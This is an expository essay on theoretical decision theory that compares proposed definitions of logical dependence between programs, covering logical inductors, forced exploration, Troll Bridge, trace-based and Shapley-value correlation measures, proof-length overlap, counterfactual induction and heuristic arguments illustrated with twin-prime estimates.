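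Suppose the inductor is undecided about whether the agent cooperates and prices each outcome at 50 cents. Against an exact copy, "exactly one of them cooperates" is false in every game, and its price falls towards zero long before either program finishes, so c approaches 1 and d approaches 0. For the opposite program the two values are reversed, which supplies the missing sign of the dependence. For the program that computes a remote digit of π, both are about 0.5.

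Dependence between the agent and its near copy can now be a matter of degree. If the copy matches the agent in 90% of games, equally often whichever way the agent chooses, and no efficient method can pick out the exceptions, then c approaches 0.9 and d approaches 0.1, so the agent cooperates. The 90% now has a definite meaning as a market price that no efficient trader can keep profiting from. This is a gain over the proof-based approach, which did not cover this case.

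The approach works because logical inductors can learn a relation between two outputs before they can compute either one. Until then, their probabilities can reflect the dependence, which disappears once they compute either output.

### Knowing too much and too little

The dependence disappears once the predictor can work out Y by itself, so the definition does not work for facts that are already known. TsviBT raises this objection himself, and says at the outset that he does not think the idea works as stated.

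*Operationalizing FDT* responds by going back to a time before the reasoner knew the answers. With a logical inductor, this could mean using prices from an earlier day. The essay gives no specific method for forgetting a fact in general. It suggests only that one might restore a saved state or find a way to erase particular arguments from the agent's reasoning, and notes that a good model of the world might support neither.

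Someone still has to choose which day's estimates to use. Consider again the near copy whose match rate is 90% overall but only 60% against related programs. On an early day, the inductor's estimates reflect only the overall rate, and the agent should cooperate. Later they reflect the lower rate, with c at 0.6 and d at 0.4, and defecting is better by 2.6 to 1.8. Later still, the estimates settle on what the near copy does, and defecting is better because c and d have become equal. The middle estimate seems best, but choosing it requires a rule for which discoveries count as learning about the relation and which count as learning the answer, and the inductor doesn't provide one.

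Going back further can leave prices that mean nothing. Nearly all the theorems about logical inductors describe what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor would still be one if every price on day 23 were set to zero. They also prove that no computable function gives a date by which the price of every theorem will be close to $1, since such a function could be used to decide which statements are provable. Conditional probabilities can be worse, because early on the inductor may price "A and B" at 12 cents and B at 1 cent, which would make the probability of A given B 1,200%. The formal definition caps the ratio at 1.

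There may also be no day on which the inductor has learned how two programs are related but not what they output, because it might learn the relation only from examples that also reveal the outputs. TsviBT describes a similar difficulty with recognizing a computation inside a larger one. If the description of where to look is long, the predictor may need more time to recognize the computation than to work out the answer directly. This weakens the hope of finding copies written in obscure code, which was one attraction of the approach. If the predictor can run the opponent faster than it can recognize it as a copy, it never detects the dependence before it has the result.

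The size of K causes a related problem. A predictor needs more time to process a larger K, and with enough time it can compute Y directly. Adding irrelevant facts to K can therefore make a real dependence disappear, even though neither program has changed.

Different predictors can also disagree while reasoning equally well, because they use X's output in different ways when guessing Y's. TsviBT compares this to the choice of programming language in Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction that favours hypotheses with short programs. The choice of language matters less as evidence grows, and he sees some hope that the choice of predictor would also matter less in large enough cases. Even so, when an agent faces a single choice and the estimated match rate is near 5/7, a small difference between predictors changes the decision.

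### Actions that are almost never taken

A decision theory built on logical inductors faces two main obstacles. It is hard to set aside the results of computations that the inductor has already learned, and the agent never sees what would have happened if it had acted differently.

Suppose the agent has learned to cooperate in every game of the series. The price of "the agent defects" then falls towards zero, say to 0.1 cents. If "the agent defects and the other cooperates" costs 0.01 cents, d is 0.1 and defecting looks worth 1.4. If it costs 0.09 cents, d is 0.9 and defecting looks worth 4.6. These two possible prices differ by only 0.08 cents, and neither share will ever pay out because the agent does not defect. Traders therefore have very little reason to correct the ratio d, even though the agent's decision depends on it.

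Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor's probabilities on a statement gives a logical inductor for the original axioms plus that statement, but this theorem guarantees nothing about the option that the agent rejects. If the statement is "the agent defects" and the agent in fact cooperates, the new axioms contradict each other. Once the deductive process reveals the contradiction, there is no consistent way to value a trader's shares. No trader then counts as exploiting the market, so any prices satisfy the definition.

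A probabilistic agent can get stuck in the five-and-ten problem for this reason. If it starts with a low estimate of the value of taking the $10, it takes the $5, and the probability it assigns to taking the $10 falls towards zero. Its low estimate may then survive indefinitely because it lacks experience of taking the $10, even without a spurious proof.

The usual remedy is forced exploration, in which the agent takes each action on a small fraction of occasions, such as 1%, regardless of its estimates. It picks these occasions by a rule that the traders cannot predict, so the price of "the agent takes the $10" stays near 1 cent and the shares sometimes pay out. If the conditional probability is wrong by 0.8, the related share is mispriced by 0.8 cents, and traders can profit from that every day until the price is right. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent occasionally takes the $10,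 its estimate for that action rises, and it switches to taking the $10.

Exploration sometimes makes the agent take an action it has good reason to avoid, which would be a poor policy if one of the actions were fatal. Exploration can also alter the dependence it is supposed to measure.

Suppose two near copies play each other repeatedly, and both normally cooperate. Each explores in 1% of games, on its own schedule. When one explores by defecting, the other still cooperates 99% of the time. Defecting therefore earns an average of 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.96, while cooperating earns 0.99 × 3 = 2.97. Both programs learn that defecting earns more and switch to it. After that, exploring by cooperating earns 0.03 and defecting earns 1.04, so they have no reason to switch back. Each has measured what happens when its act changes and its reasoning doesn't, which is how CDT evaluates acts. If both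 explored in the same games, as exact copies with the same input would, defecting would earn 1 and they would go on cooperating. The result therefore depends on the exploration schedules the programmers chose, which are unrelated to how the two programs reason.

### Troll Bridge

Troll Bridge, a decision problem due to Sam Eisenstat, tests whether agents that use probabilities escape the Löbian failures of agents that search for proofs. An agent can cross a bridge or stay. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying is worth 0, and being on the bridge when it blows up is worth −10. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason. For agents that search for proofs, the bad reason is an inconsistency in their formal system. For agents that explore, the bad reason is exploration, so the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses even though its estimates favour staying.

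Consider an agent that treats everything PA proves as certain. It takes the action with the higher conditional expected value, except on the rare occasions when it explores. Let T be the statement "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up". The argument then has the same form as in the five-and-ten problem:

1. Suppose T has a proof. The agent is then certain of T.
2. The agent's estimate for crossing is therefore −10, and its estimate for staying is 0.
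3. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be exploring.
4. The troll responds to exploration by blowing up the bridge, so T is true.
5. PA can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves T.
6. The agent is certain of T and stays.

The agent's belief is true, since it crosses only when it explores, and the bridge then blows up. But if its estimates had favoured crossing, it would have crossed safely and gained 10. Exploration was supposed to correct mistaken estimates of this kind, but here each exploratory crossing confirms the estimate.

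The derivation applies most directly to an idealized agent that is certain of every theorem. A logical inductor only approaches that certainty, and there is no computable limit on how long it takes, so step 1 need not hold on any particular day. But an agent that learns from experience can end up in the same position without Löb's theorem. If it starts out expecting the bridge to blow up, it crosses only to explore, and every crossing it sees ends badly. An agent that starts out expecting a safe crossing crosses deliberately and finds that it was right. The pessimistic agent never sees a deliberate crossing, so it can't learn from its data that one would be safe.

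One reply is that Troll Bridge is unfair because the troll punishes the agent's reason for crossing, and someone could design a similar punishment for almost any way of making decisions. Staying may also be sensible if the agent really would cross only by exploring. That is a fair defence of staying, but not of the estimate behind it. The agent needed to know what would happen if it decided to cross, but its probabilities describe what happens when it decides to stay and crosses anyway through exploration. Troll Bridge is therefore good evidence that replacing proofs with probabilities does not, by itself, give an agent the right logical counterfactuals. It is weaker evidence about how often an agent would go wrong in problems that weren't designed around its reasoning.

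### When two reasoners disagree

If dependence is relative to a predictor, two careful reasoners can disagree about the dependence between the same programs. Suppose two agents who follow EDT, Ana and Ben, must jointly decide whether to take an action that has a small downside for them. They want a distant program to help them in return, but they can't communicate with it or run it. Ana thinks the program will help with probability 0.9 if they act and 0.3 if they don't. Ben thinks the probability is almost the same either way.

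They can't settle this by waiting for the result. If they act, they may learn whether the program helped, but they will never learn what it would have done if they hadn't acted. They also can't look up the program's output, because their action would then no longer be evidence about it.

One proposal is to compare their track records. Ana and Ben each reached their estimates using general rules of thumb about how programs behave, and they can check those rules against many other computations. If Ana's rules have done better on those, that is a reason to trust her estimate here. With logical inductors, they could combine the bets of the most successful traders from both markets. A more thorough version would put all the traders into a single market from the start and give it all the information that either market has received.

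Combining the best traders takes much less computation than running a single market, but it can overrate some of them. A trader's profits depend on its competitors, so one of Ana's traders may look skilful only because the others in her market were poor. Running a single market avoids this problem. Combining the best traders may still be good enough if Ana and Ben have specialized in areas of mathematics that have little to do with each other.

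A deeper objection is that a good record on checkable questions may not carry over to uncheckable ones. Every prediction in the record concerns something that turned out to be true or false, whereas the disagreement is partly about what would follow from an action that Ana and Ben do not take. The proposal's answer is that they don't know which option they will take until they choose, so they have to apply the same rules to both, and experience corrects those rules. This is a reason to expect the rules to do reasonably well on average, but it does not show that they are right about this program, or that there is any fact for them to be right about.

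Training the rules for longer can also make things worse, because Ana and Ben learn more outputs and the rules may come to rely on facts that Ana and Ben should set aside for this decision. They could try to start again with a market that happens to have good rules and none of the unwanted knowledge, but they would already need to know which rules are good to recognize such a market.

The disagreement is harder to state when it is between the two players in a prisoner's dilemma, because each is estimating how the other's choice varies with its own. These are different conditional probabilities, so both players could be right. They can still share their rules and check them against the same examples. But they may be able to change the dependence while they discuss it. If both decide to follow the output of a third program, that program links their choices, however weak the link was before.

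## Can shared structure in computations or proofs define dependence?

Ana's and Ben's estimates depend on what each of them knows, but the programs they are judging are fixed. Anyone with enough computing power can run two programs, record every step and compare the records. A definition based only on such records would give everyone the same answer, and learning the outputs would not change it, so nobody would have to forget them.

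### Comparing computations step by step

*Logical Correlation*, a post by the pseudonymous writer niplav, proposes a formula of this kind. The formula should put an agent close to its near-identical twin and far from a program that might give the same answers for completely different reasons. A twin with a slightly longer fingernail is, strictly speaking, a different algorithm, but its internal states are almost the same as the agent's, so it makes sense to cooperate with it. With the other program, a slight change in the input could make the output radically different. niplav calls the formula premature and ad hoc.

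The programs run on a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one cell of a long tape at a time. A program's trace is the list of tape contents after each step, and its last entry is the output. The formula compares the outputs and then works backwards through the traces:

D = d(o₁, o₂) + 1 − e<sup>−S</sup>, where S = γ·d₁ + γ²·d₂ + γ³·d₃ + …

Here o₁ and o₂ are the outputs, and d is a distance between two strings, such as the number of places where they differ. The term d₁ is the distance between the two tapes one step before the programs halt, d₂ is the distance two steps before, and so on back to the start of the shorter run. The discount γ makes early steps count for less. A low D means a high logical correlation.

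Take three small programs that write on a blank tape of three cells, and let γ be 0.5.

| Program | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 000 | 100 | 110 | 111 |
| Right-to-left | 000 | 001 | 011 | 111 |
| Unfinished | 000 | 100 | 110 | 110 |

The left-to-right and right-to-left programs have the same output, but their tapes differ in two places at each of the two steps before the output. So S is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5, and D is 1 − e<sup>−1.5</sup>, or about 0.78. The unfinished program has the same trace as the left-to-right one until the last step, so S is 0. Its output differs from the left-to-right program's in one place, so D is 1.

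Differences between traces always add less than 1 to D, so the outputs always matter more. In a single prisoner's dilemma, where the output is one bit (cooperate or defect), a program's D is below 1 exactly when its output matches the agent's. *Logical Correlation* questions this weighting by comparing two programs. One computes the agent's output in a completely different way, and the other runs the agent's code and then flips every bit. The agent seems to have much more control over the second program, but the formula puts it further away. niplav accepts this for now.

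The formula also badly misjudges some programs that give the same output. Suppose the agent deliberates for a million steps, wipes its tape clean and writes a 1 for "cooperate". A second program only writes a 1 on a blank tape. It runs for one step, so the formula compares only the blank tapes just before the 1 appears, and D is 0. The agent would treat a program that always cooperates as an exact copy, and earn 3 when it could have earned 5.

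The program that only writes a 1 also breaks the triangle inequality, which niplav wants D to satisfy. Under this inequality, a program cannot be very close to two others that are far from each other. But this program is at distance 0 from every agent that wipes its tape before cooperating, however differently those agents deliberate. An optional penalty for unequal running times would deal with this case, but it would also give a large D between an agent and a copy of it that waits a million steps before starting. Without the penalty, D for that copy is correctly 0.

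A more basic problem is that computing D requires running both programs, so an agent that computes D to make a decision has already worked out its own output. niplav would also prefer a measure that doesn't require running the programs.

### Measuring what each cell contributes

The right-to-left program is the left-to-right program with the directions swapped, so a good measure should treat them as nearly identical. The formula puts them 0.78 apart because it compares the contents of the tapes without checking which parts influence which. niplav's second formula is meant to compare influence directly.

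It uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. A member's Shapley value is the average difference it makes by joining, over every order in which the team could assemble. Here the team consists of the cells on the tape at a given step, and a cell "joins" by flipping its bit before the program continues. The method divides credit among the cells for one chosen bit of the output.

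Suppose the tape has two cells, both 0. If the program outputs the value of the left cell, flipping that cell changes the output and flipping the right cell doesn't, so the Shapley values are 1 for the left cell and 0 for the right. If the program outputs the value of the right cell instead, the Shapley values are reversed. If it outputs 1 when at least one cell is 1, whichever cell is flipped first changes the output, so each cell has a Shapley value of 0.5.

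Every step of a run has a list of such values, one for each cell, and niplav uses these lists to characterize the program. The formula first reorders the cells of one tape to make the two programs' lists match as closely as possible, using the same reordering at every step. It then compares the lists step by step, working back from the end. The distance is 0 if the output bits agree and the lists match perfectly, and it is always below 2. Swapping the two cells makes the left-cell and right-cell programs match perfectly, so reversed tapes are no longer a problem.

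An advantage of this approach is that its suppositions are all possible. "What if this cell had held a 1?" has a definite answer: whatever the program does when it continues from the altered tape. But finding all the answers takes a lot of computation, because a tape of 100 cells has about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations of flips, and the program has to run from each of them at every step. Some of the altered runs may never halt, and then the Shapley value is undefined.

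Programs that behave differently can also have the same fingerprint. If both cells start at 0, a program that outputs 1 only when both cells are 1 changes its output on the second flip. The cell that flips second gets the credit, so each cell again averages 0.5. "At least one" and "both" therefore have the same values at that step.

niplav is unhappy with the rearrangements because they are too permissive. If one program works like another with every pair of neighbouring cells swapped, the two seem quite dissimilar, but the formula can undo the swaps and count them as alike. One remedy would be to penalise rearrangements that take many swaps, but this also penalises reversing the tape. In fact, it can't separate the two cases at all. Reversing a tape of 100 cells takes 50 swaps, and so does exchanging every pair of neighbours.

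The order of the steps causes a similar problem. Two programs might use almost the same method for each half of their output, but one computes the left half first and the other the right half. Their logical correlation should be high, but the formula scores them as quite different because it compares them one step at a time. niplav knows of no fix that isn't an even uglier hack.

An exact symmetry between two computations can sometimes show dependence without a measure of the distance between them. *Functional Decision Theory Not Even Wrong Also Wrong* describes an agent in a red room playing against its twin in a blue room. The agent supposes that it cooperates and considers the trace of the computation that led to this choice. Swapping "red" and "blue" throughout gives another legal trace, so the agent would also cooperate in a blue room. Translating a program into another language doesn't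 change its behaviour either, so the twin cooperates even if its code is in a different language. The same reasoning shows that if the agent defects, so does the twin. A bit-by-bit comparison of the two traces would show differences wherever a colour appears. But the argument works only if the agent can prove that the swap makes no difference, so it does not extend to a near copy that matches 90% of the time.

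### Similarity is not dependence

One reader asked niplav why logical correlation should be a distance. Ordinary correlation can be positive, negative or zero, and replacing a statement with its negation reverses the sign. A distance starts at 0 for identical programs and only increases, so it has no value that means "unrelated" and no range that means "opposite".

This does little harm in the prisoner's dilemma, since the agent should defect against unrelated and opposite programs alike, but it can matter in other games. Suppose pressing a button costs the agent 1, and the agent receives 5 if another program doesn't press its own button. The agent shouldn't press if the other program is unrelated. If the other program is its opposite, the agent should press, because the other program then doesn't and the agent gains 4. If the agent doesn't press, the opposite program does, and the agent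 gets nothing. An agent that knows only that the other program is "far away" can't tell whether that program is unrelated or opposite.

Another reader thought the whole framing was wrong because programs almost never control each other. Programs can coordinate by following a third program, which the reader called a contract, even if they have almost nothing else in common. A measure of overall similarity wouldn't detect this, or the effect of adding a final "do the opposite" to the agent's code, which changes very little of the code but reverses every answer. The relevant test for a decision is whether the two outputs come from the same part of a computation.

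niplav considers several alternatives. Bisimilarity, a standard notion of equivalence in computer science, gives only a yes or no. Another option is to translate both programs into causal graphs and compare the graphs, which niplav hasn't explored much. The most promising may be to run both programs from many different starting tapes and measure the mutual information between their traces, which is how much knowing one trace reduces uncertainty about the other. niplav would not be surprised if this turned out to be the right definition.

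Varying the starting tapes makes the behavior of fixed programs vary, which solves the problem that logical facts never vary. But the mutual information is then an average over starting tapes, and somebody has to choose which tapes to include. That choice can determine whether the agent cooperates, as with the near copy's two match rates. Like TsviBT's measures, mutual information has no sign.

### Proofs that share their steps

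There is also a kind of mutual information for fixed objects. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K(X), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. K(X, Y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both X and Y. The algorithmic mutual information of the two strings is

K(X) + K(Y) − K(X, Y),

which is the program length saved by describing them together. If X is a string of 1,000 random bits, K(X) is about 1,000. If Y is the same string, a program that outputs X needs only a short addition to output it again, so the algorithmic mutual information is about 1,000 bits. If Y is a different random string, it is about 0. Neither string has to be uncertain for this to work.

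Applying it directly to two programs' decisions is useless, because "cooperate" and "defect" are such short strings that there is nothing to save. *Operationalizing FDT* applies the idea to proofs instead. Two facts are non-independent if, informally, their shortest proofs share structure. Let L(A) be the length of the shortest proof of A. Then the overlap between A and B is

L(A) + L(B) − L(A and B),

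and the two facts depend on each other if it is greater than 0. Suppose the shortest proof of A has 1,000 symbols and the shortest proof of B has 1,200. If the shortest proof of both together has 1,500, the overlap is 700 symbols. The essay would eventually replace proofs with heuristic arguments, which support a claim without proving it.

This definition does well on some of the five opponents. Suppose the only way to prove that the agent cooperates is to go through its run, which takes 1,000 symbols. Proving that its exact copy cooperates takes another 1,000, but a proof of both needs only one run and a line to establish that the programs are the same, so the overlap is close to 1,000. A proof about a remote digit of π shares no steps with the agent's run, so the overlap is about 0, even if the outputs happen to match. The program that always cooperates, which counted as a copy under the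 trace formula, has a very short proof and so almost no overlap with the agent. These overlaps stay the same when someone announces the outputs.

Measuring the Kolmogorov complexity of the proofs, rather than their length, gives almost the same result as measuring the complexity of the statements. A fixed program can take any provable statement, go through all possible proofs in order of length and output the first one that works, so specifying the shortest proof takes only a fixed number of bits beyond those needed to specify the statement. The algorithmic mutual information of two such proofs is therefore almost the same as that of the two statements. By this measure, "The agent's code outputs 'cooperate'" and "the agent's code has an even number of symbols" would be strongly dependent, because both statements contain the code. Taking the statements as given and measuring only the information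 the proofs add would give almost no dependence for any pair, even the agent and its copy.

Counting symbols in the proof avoids this, because a long proof stays long even when a short program can find it. The other solution is to limit how long the program may take to output the proof. The limit must be too short for the program to search for the proof. If the proof is a record of the agent's run, the limit must also be shorter than that run, because otherwise a short program could produce the proof by running the agent.

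### Subtracting what everything shares

A separate problem with proof length is that nearly all proofs about programs share axioms, the definition of a Turing machine and lemmas about arithmetic. Suppose two otherwise unrelated proofs of 1,000 and 1,200 symbols both begin with the same 300 symbols of preliminaries. A joint proof needs the preliminaries only once, so it has 1,900 symbols and the overlap is 300, which makes the two facts dependent under the definition as it stands.

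The obvious remedy is to take the preliminaries as given and not count their symbols. The unrelated proofs then have 700 and 900 symbols separately and 1,600 together, so they no longer overlap. If the related proofs above used the same preliminaries, they would have 700 and 900 symbols separately and 1,200 together, so 400 of the original 700 symbols of overlap would remain. Leaving out shared material in this way also gives a form of conditional independence, which the algorithmic Markov condition uses to link causal graphs to fixed strings.

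However, someone has to decide what counts as background. If the library of free lemmas includes "the agent cooperates", the remaining proof of that fact has length 0, and the overlap with the copy falls to 0. Probabilities have the same difficulty with facts that are already known. It is less severe here, because a list of standard axioms and definitions is easier to agree on than a past state of someone's knowledge. But useful lemmas range from general arithmetic to detailed results about one particular program, with no obvious cutoff. Slepnev's objection to comparing proof lengths also applies, because the lengths depend on the formal system.

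Even with the background settled, the agent can't decide whether to cooperate from an overlap of 400 symbols. It needs c and d, the probabilities that the other program cooperates if the agent cooperates and if the agent defects, and the definition gives no way to calculate them from the overlap. Dividing the overlap by the length of the shorter proof gives a number between 0 and 1, but not a probability. Suppose someone edits the last few lines of the agent's code. The proofs about the original and edited programs might share 90% of their steps whether the edit reverses the answer in one game out of ten or in every game.

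### Why a decision still needs a sign

Under the loosest version of the definition in *Operationalizing FDT*, two facts are non-independent if having a proof of one helps to write a proof of the other. A reader asked in the comments about negative dependence, since this definition sounds like it covers only positive dependence. With probabilities, A can also make B less likely, and then P(A) × P(B) is greater than P(A and B).

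The reply was that a proof of A can't make B harder to prove. Joining separate proofs of A and B proves both, so a joint proof never needs to be longer than the two combined, plus a few symbols to say "therefore A and B".

That is correct, but it does not give the agent what it needs. Suppose the agent cooperates, so a program that reverses its answer defects. The proof that this program defects includes the agent's run, and it overlaps with the proof of "the agent cooperates" almost as much as the proof for the exact copy does.

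Inferring the sign of the dependence from the two programs' outputs works for the exact copy and the opposite program, but it can fail for others. Under this rule, a large overlap counts as positive dependence when the programs give the same answer and as negative dependence when they give different answers. Consider an opponent that first runs the agent's code. It then runs a short calculation if the agent cooperates and a very long one if the agent defects, but both happen to result in cooperation. The opponent always cooperates, so the agent should defect and earn 5.

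Now suppose the agent in fact cooperates. Its run takes 1,000 symbols to write out, the short calculation takes 200 and the long one takes 5,000. The shortest proof that the opponent cooperates uses the agent's run and the short calculation, which takes about 1,200 symbols. A proof without the agent's run would have to check both calculations, which takes 5,200. The overlap with "the agent cooperates" is therefore about 1,000 symbols, and the outputs match, just as they do for an exact copy. This opponent differs from a copy only in what happens if the agent defects, and the shortest proof does not cover that case.

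The definition can't be applied directly to "the agent defects", because that statement is false and a consistent system has no proof of it. An overlap between proofs can therefore show that two facts have a common source, but we can't use it to compare the option the agent takes with the one it rejects.

### Measuring the distance to a contradiction

False statements have no proofs, but they do have disproofs, some longer than others. Researchers looking for a theory of logical counterfactuals informally conjectured that B would really have happened if A had been true, provided that "if A, then B" has a short proof and "if A, then not B" has only much longer ones. They nicknamed this conjecture the Trolljecture.

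For an agent that cooperates with its copy, the conjecture gives the right answer. "If the agent defects, the copy defects" has a very short proof, because the agent and the copy are the same program. "If the agent defects, the copy cooperates" is also provable, but only by tracing the agent's whole run to show that it doesn't defect. The conjecture is deliberately vague about how much longer a proof has to be and what would "really" have happened.

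*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* shows that it fails in at least one case. An agent can take action 1 or action 2. Action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 10", and otherwise takes action 2. PA can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 10".
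2. PA can verify that the agent found this proof and acted on it, so PA also proves that the agent takes action 1.
3. PA therefore proves that the agent gets 10. The agent gets 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves that PA is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.
5. So PA is inconsistent, and the agent gets 0.

PA therefore proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0". If PA is consistent, it can't prove that action 1 yields 10, because the agent would then take action 1 and the argument above would make PA inconsistent. So the agent takes action 2 and gets 5, and the conjecture implies that action 1 would have yielded 0. But PA's consistency has nothing to do with what this agent does, so it seems clear that action 1 would have yielded 10. The post argues that this intuition deserves more trust than the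 conjecture, which seems right. The proof works backwards from the agent's action to what PA must have proved to cause it, whereas the agent needs to know what follows from the action to make a decision.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to turn proof length into a numerical valuation. Its author is not very confident that the claim is true as stated, and makes it only for "third person" counterfactuals, which an outside observer uses to judge a program. The paper leaves open what would happen to an agent that made its own decisions this way.

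Counterfactual induction, a variant of logical induction, builds a market on the same idea. Ordinary logical inductors run into trouble with actions that an agent never takes, because the shares that set the conditional probability never pay out. In the new market, traders bet on what is true under a supposition A, even if A is false. A share in B pays out a score, which comes from the length of proofs. The simplest version is

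score of B, supposing A = (length of the shortest contradiction from A and B) ÷ (length of the shortest contradiction from A alone).

If adding B leads to a contradiction much sooner, B fits badly with the supposition and gets a low score. But this simple version fails when B has nothing to do with A. Neither B nor its negation leads to a contradiction sooner, so both score 1, although their scores should sum to 1. Counterfactual induction therefore treats the ratio only as an upper limit on the score, and requires the two scores to sum to 1.

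Suppose again that the agent in fact cooperates in each game, and that refuting "the agent defects" takes 1,000 symbols. Then d can be the score of "the opponent cooperates" on the supposition that the agent defects. The lengths below are invented.

| Opponent | Contradiction if it cooperates | Contradiction if it defects | Allowed values of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 10 symbols | 1,000 symbols | 0 to 0.01 |
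| Opposite program | 1,000 symbols | 20 symbols | 0.98 to 1 |
| Near copy, with no short proof of how it relates to the agent | 1,000 symbols | 1,000 symbols | 0 to 1 |
| Remote digit of π, taking 5,000 symbols to check | 1,000 symbols | 1,000 symbols | 0 to 1 |

This clearly improves on overlapping proofs. The score distinguishes the copy from the opposite program, and it applies to the option the agent rejects. But it doesn't help with the near copy, because a 90% match rate across many games doesn't give a short proof about this one.

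The π program is a more worrying case. If the digit is even, the program cooperates and c is 1, because supposing a true statement leaves the other facts as they are. But nothing requires d to be 1 as well. If the market settles on 0.3 for d, defecting looks worth 2.2 and cooperating 3, so the agent cooperates as if its choice could change a digit of π. Arithmetic raises a similar problem. Supposing that 52 × 63 is 3126 (it is 3276) seems to imply that 51 × 63 is 3063, but it shouldn't leave open whether some map needs five colours. The proof that four colours are always enough is so long that it isn't used in the shortest contradiction, so the score allows either answer.

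The scores must also meet three other conditions. Statements that are equivalent by elementary logic must have the same score, the supposition itself must score 1, and "B or C" can't score more than the sum of the scores for B and C. The last condition is there because one can refute "B or C" by refuting B and then C. To make the conditions compatible, the denominator has to become the length of the shortest proof of a contradiction from A together with anything that follows from A by elementary logic. Even then, the proposal doesn't include a proof that scores meeting all the conditions always exist.

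Such scores need not be probabilities. Suppose exactly one of four outcomes must occur, and every group of one, two or three outcomes has a score of about 1/2. If prices had to be probabilities, the four bets on "one of these three will happen" would cost 3 in total, because each outcome appears in three of them. They pay out only 2, so a trader could sell all four for a guaranteed profit of 1. The market therefore has to allow prices that are not probabilities. This doesn't matter when an opponent can only cooperate or defect, because those two scores sum to 1. With four outcomes that score 1/2 each, the weights in an expected utility would sum to 2, and the agent would need another rule for combining them.

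The counterexample to the Trolljecture also applies to counterfactual induction. If PA is consistent, it can't refute "the agent takes action 1", because the refutation would also prove "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 10", and the agent would then take action 1. Supposing only that the agent takes action 1 therefore never leads to a contradiction, but adding "the agent gets 10" does, by the five steps above. The score of the 10 that the agent would intuitively have received is a finite length divided by an infinite one, so it is 0, the lowest possible score.

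## What do heuristic arguments add when a proof is out of reach?

Proof lengths don't help with the near copy, because no short proof connects its answer in this game to the agent's. Mathematicians have a similar problem when they can't prove how many numbers have some property. They estimate the count as if the quantities involved were unrelated, then correct for any connections they can find. This is called a heuristic argument. It supports an estimate without proving it, and further arguments can revise the estimate.

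Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, ask whether this habit can become a formal theory. All three worked at the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation. They start from the presumption of independence, a rule for estimating a product when one knows nothing about how its two factors are related:

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y]

Here E is the expected value. For two statements, the rule means multiplying their probabilities. It is only a default, and an argument that reveals a correlation overrides it. The mathematician Terence Tao had stated the idea in almost the same form in 2012, and Christiano and colleagues don't claim it as their own.

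### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but we can use a heuristic argument to estimate how many pairs lie below one million.

The prime number theorem implies that about one in ln x of the numbers near x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near one million, that is one in 13.8. If the primality of x and of x + 2 were unrelated, both would be prime for about one in 191 values of x, or 5,239 pairs per million numbers.

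But x and x + 2 are related through their small divisors. If they were independent, both would be odd a quarter of the time. They are both odd half the time, so the estimate needs a factor of 2. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. Under independence, neither number would be a multiple of 3 in 4/9 of cases, but this happens only when x leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 3, which is 1/3 of cases, so the factor is 3/4. The factor for 5 is 15/16, and the factors for larger primes are closer to 1. Multiplying the factors for all the primes gives about 1.32, which raises the estimate to 6,917.

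The true count is 8,169. Most of the remaining error comes from using the density of primes at one million throughout, even though primes are more common among smaller numbers. Using the density at each number instead improves both estimates.

| | Density at one million | Density at each number |
|---|---|---|
| Presuming independence | 5,239 | 6,247 |
| Correcting for small divisors | 6,917 | 8,248 |

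With the better density, the estimate that assumes independence is almost a quarter too low, while the corrected one is only 1% too high. So the correction captures a real dependence between mathematical facts, although nobody has proved that it holds for all large numbers.

The same method shows whether dependence is positive or negative. For x and x + 1, the first estimate would again be 5,239 pairs, but one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the factor for 2 is zero and the only pair is 2 and 3. The method also measures how strong the dependence is. For x and x + 6, the factor for 3 is 3/2 instead of 3/4, so the method predicts twice as many pairs as for x and x + 2.

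The factor of 1.32 applies to a number picked at random, but an agent in a single game faces a particular number x. The agent can see whether x is odd, and then learning that x is prime gives no further information about whether x + 2 is odd. Once the remainders of x on division by small primes are known, the default is to treat the primality of x and the primality of x + 2 as independent again. Tao recommends this kind of conditional independence. The strength of the dependence therefore varies with the arguments the agent has already taken into account.

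### What a heuristic estimator would do

A proof verifier is a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof, and accepts or rejects the proof. A heuristic estimator would take a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and return a number, G(Y | Π), as its best guess at the value of Y. A statement has the value 1 if true and 0 if false, so its estimate is a probability. The estimator doesn't look for arguments of its own, so the quality of its guess depends on the arguments it receives.

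*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Without further information, the expected value of each digit is 4.5, so the estimate of the sum is 90. A proof that the first of these digits is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. After proofs for all twenty digits, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

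The 2022 paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have:

- It gives the right value for a constant.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates (linearity).
- If there is a proof that a quantity is at least 0, some argument based on that proof keeps the estimate at least 0, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- Irrelevant arguments don't change its estimates.
- Repeating or reordering arguments doesn't change them either.
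- It presumes independence when no argument relates two quantities.

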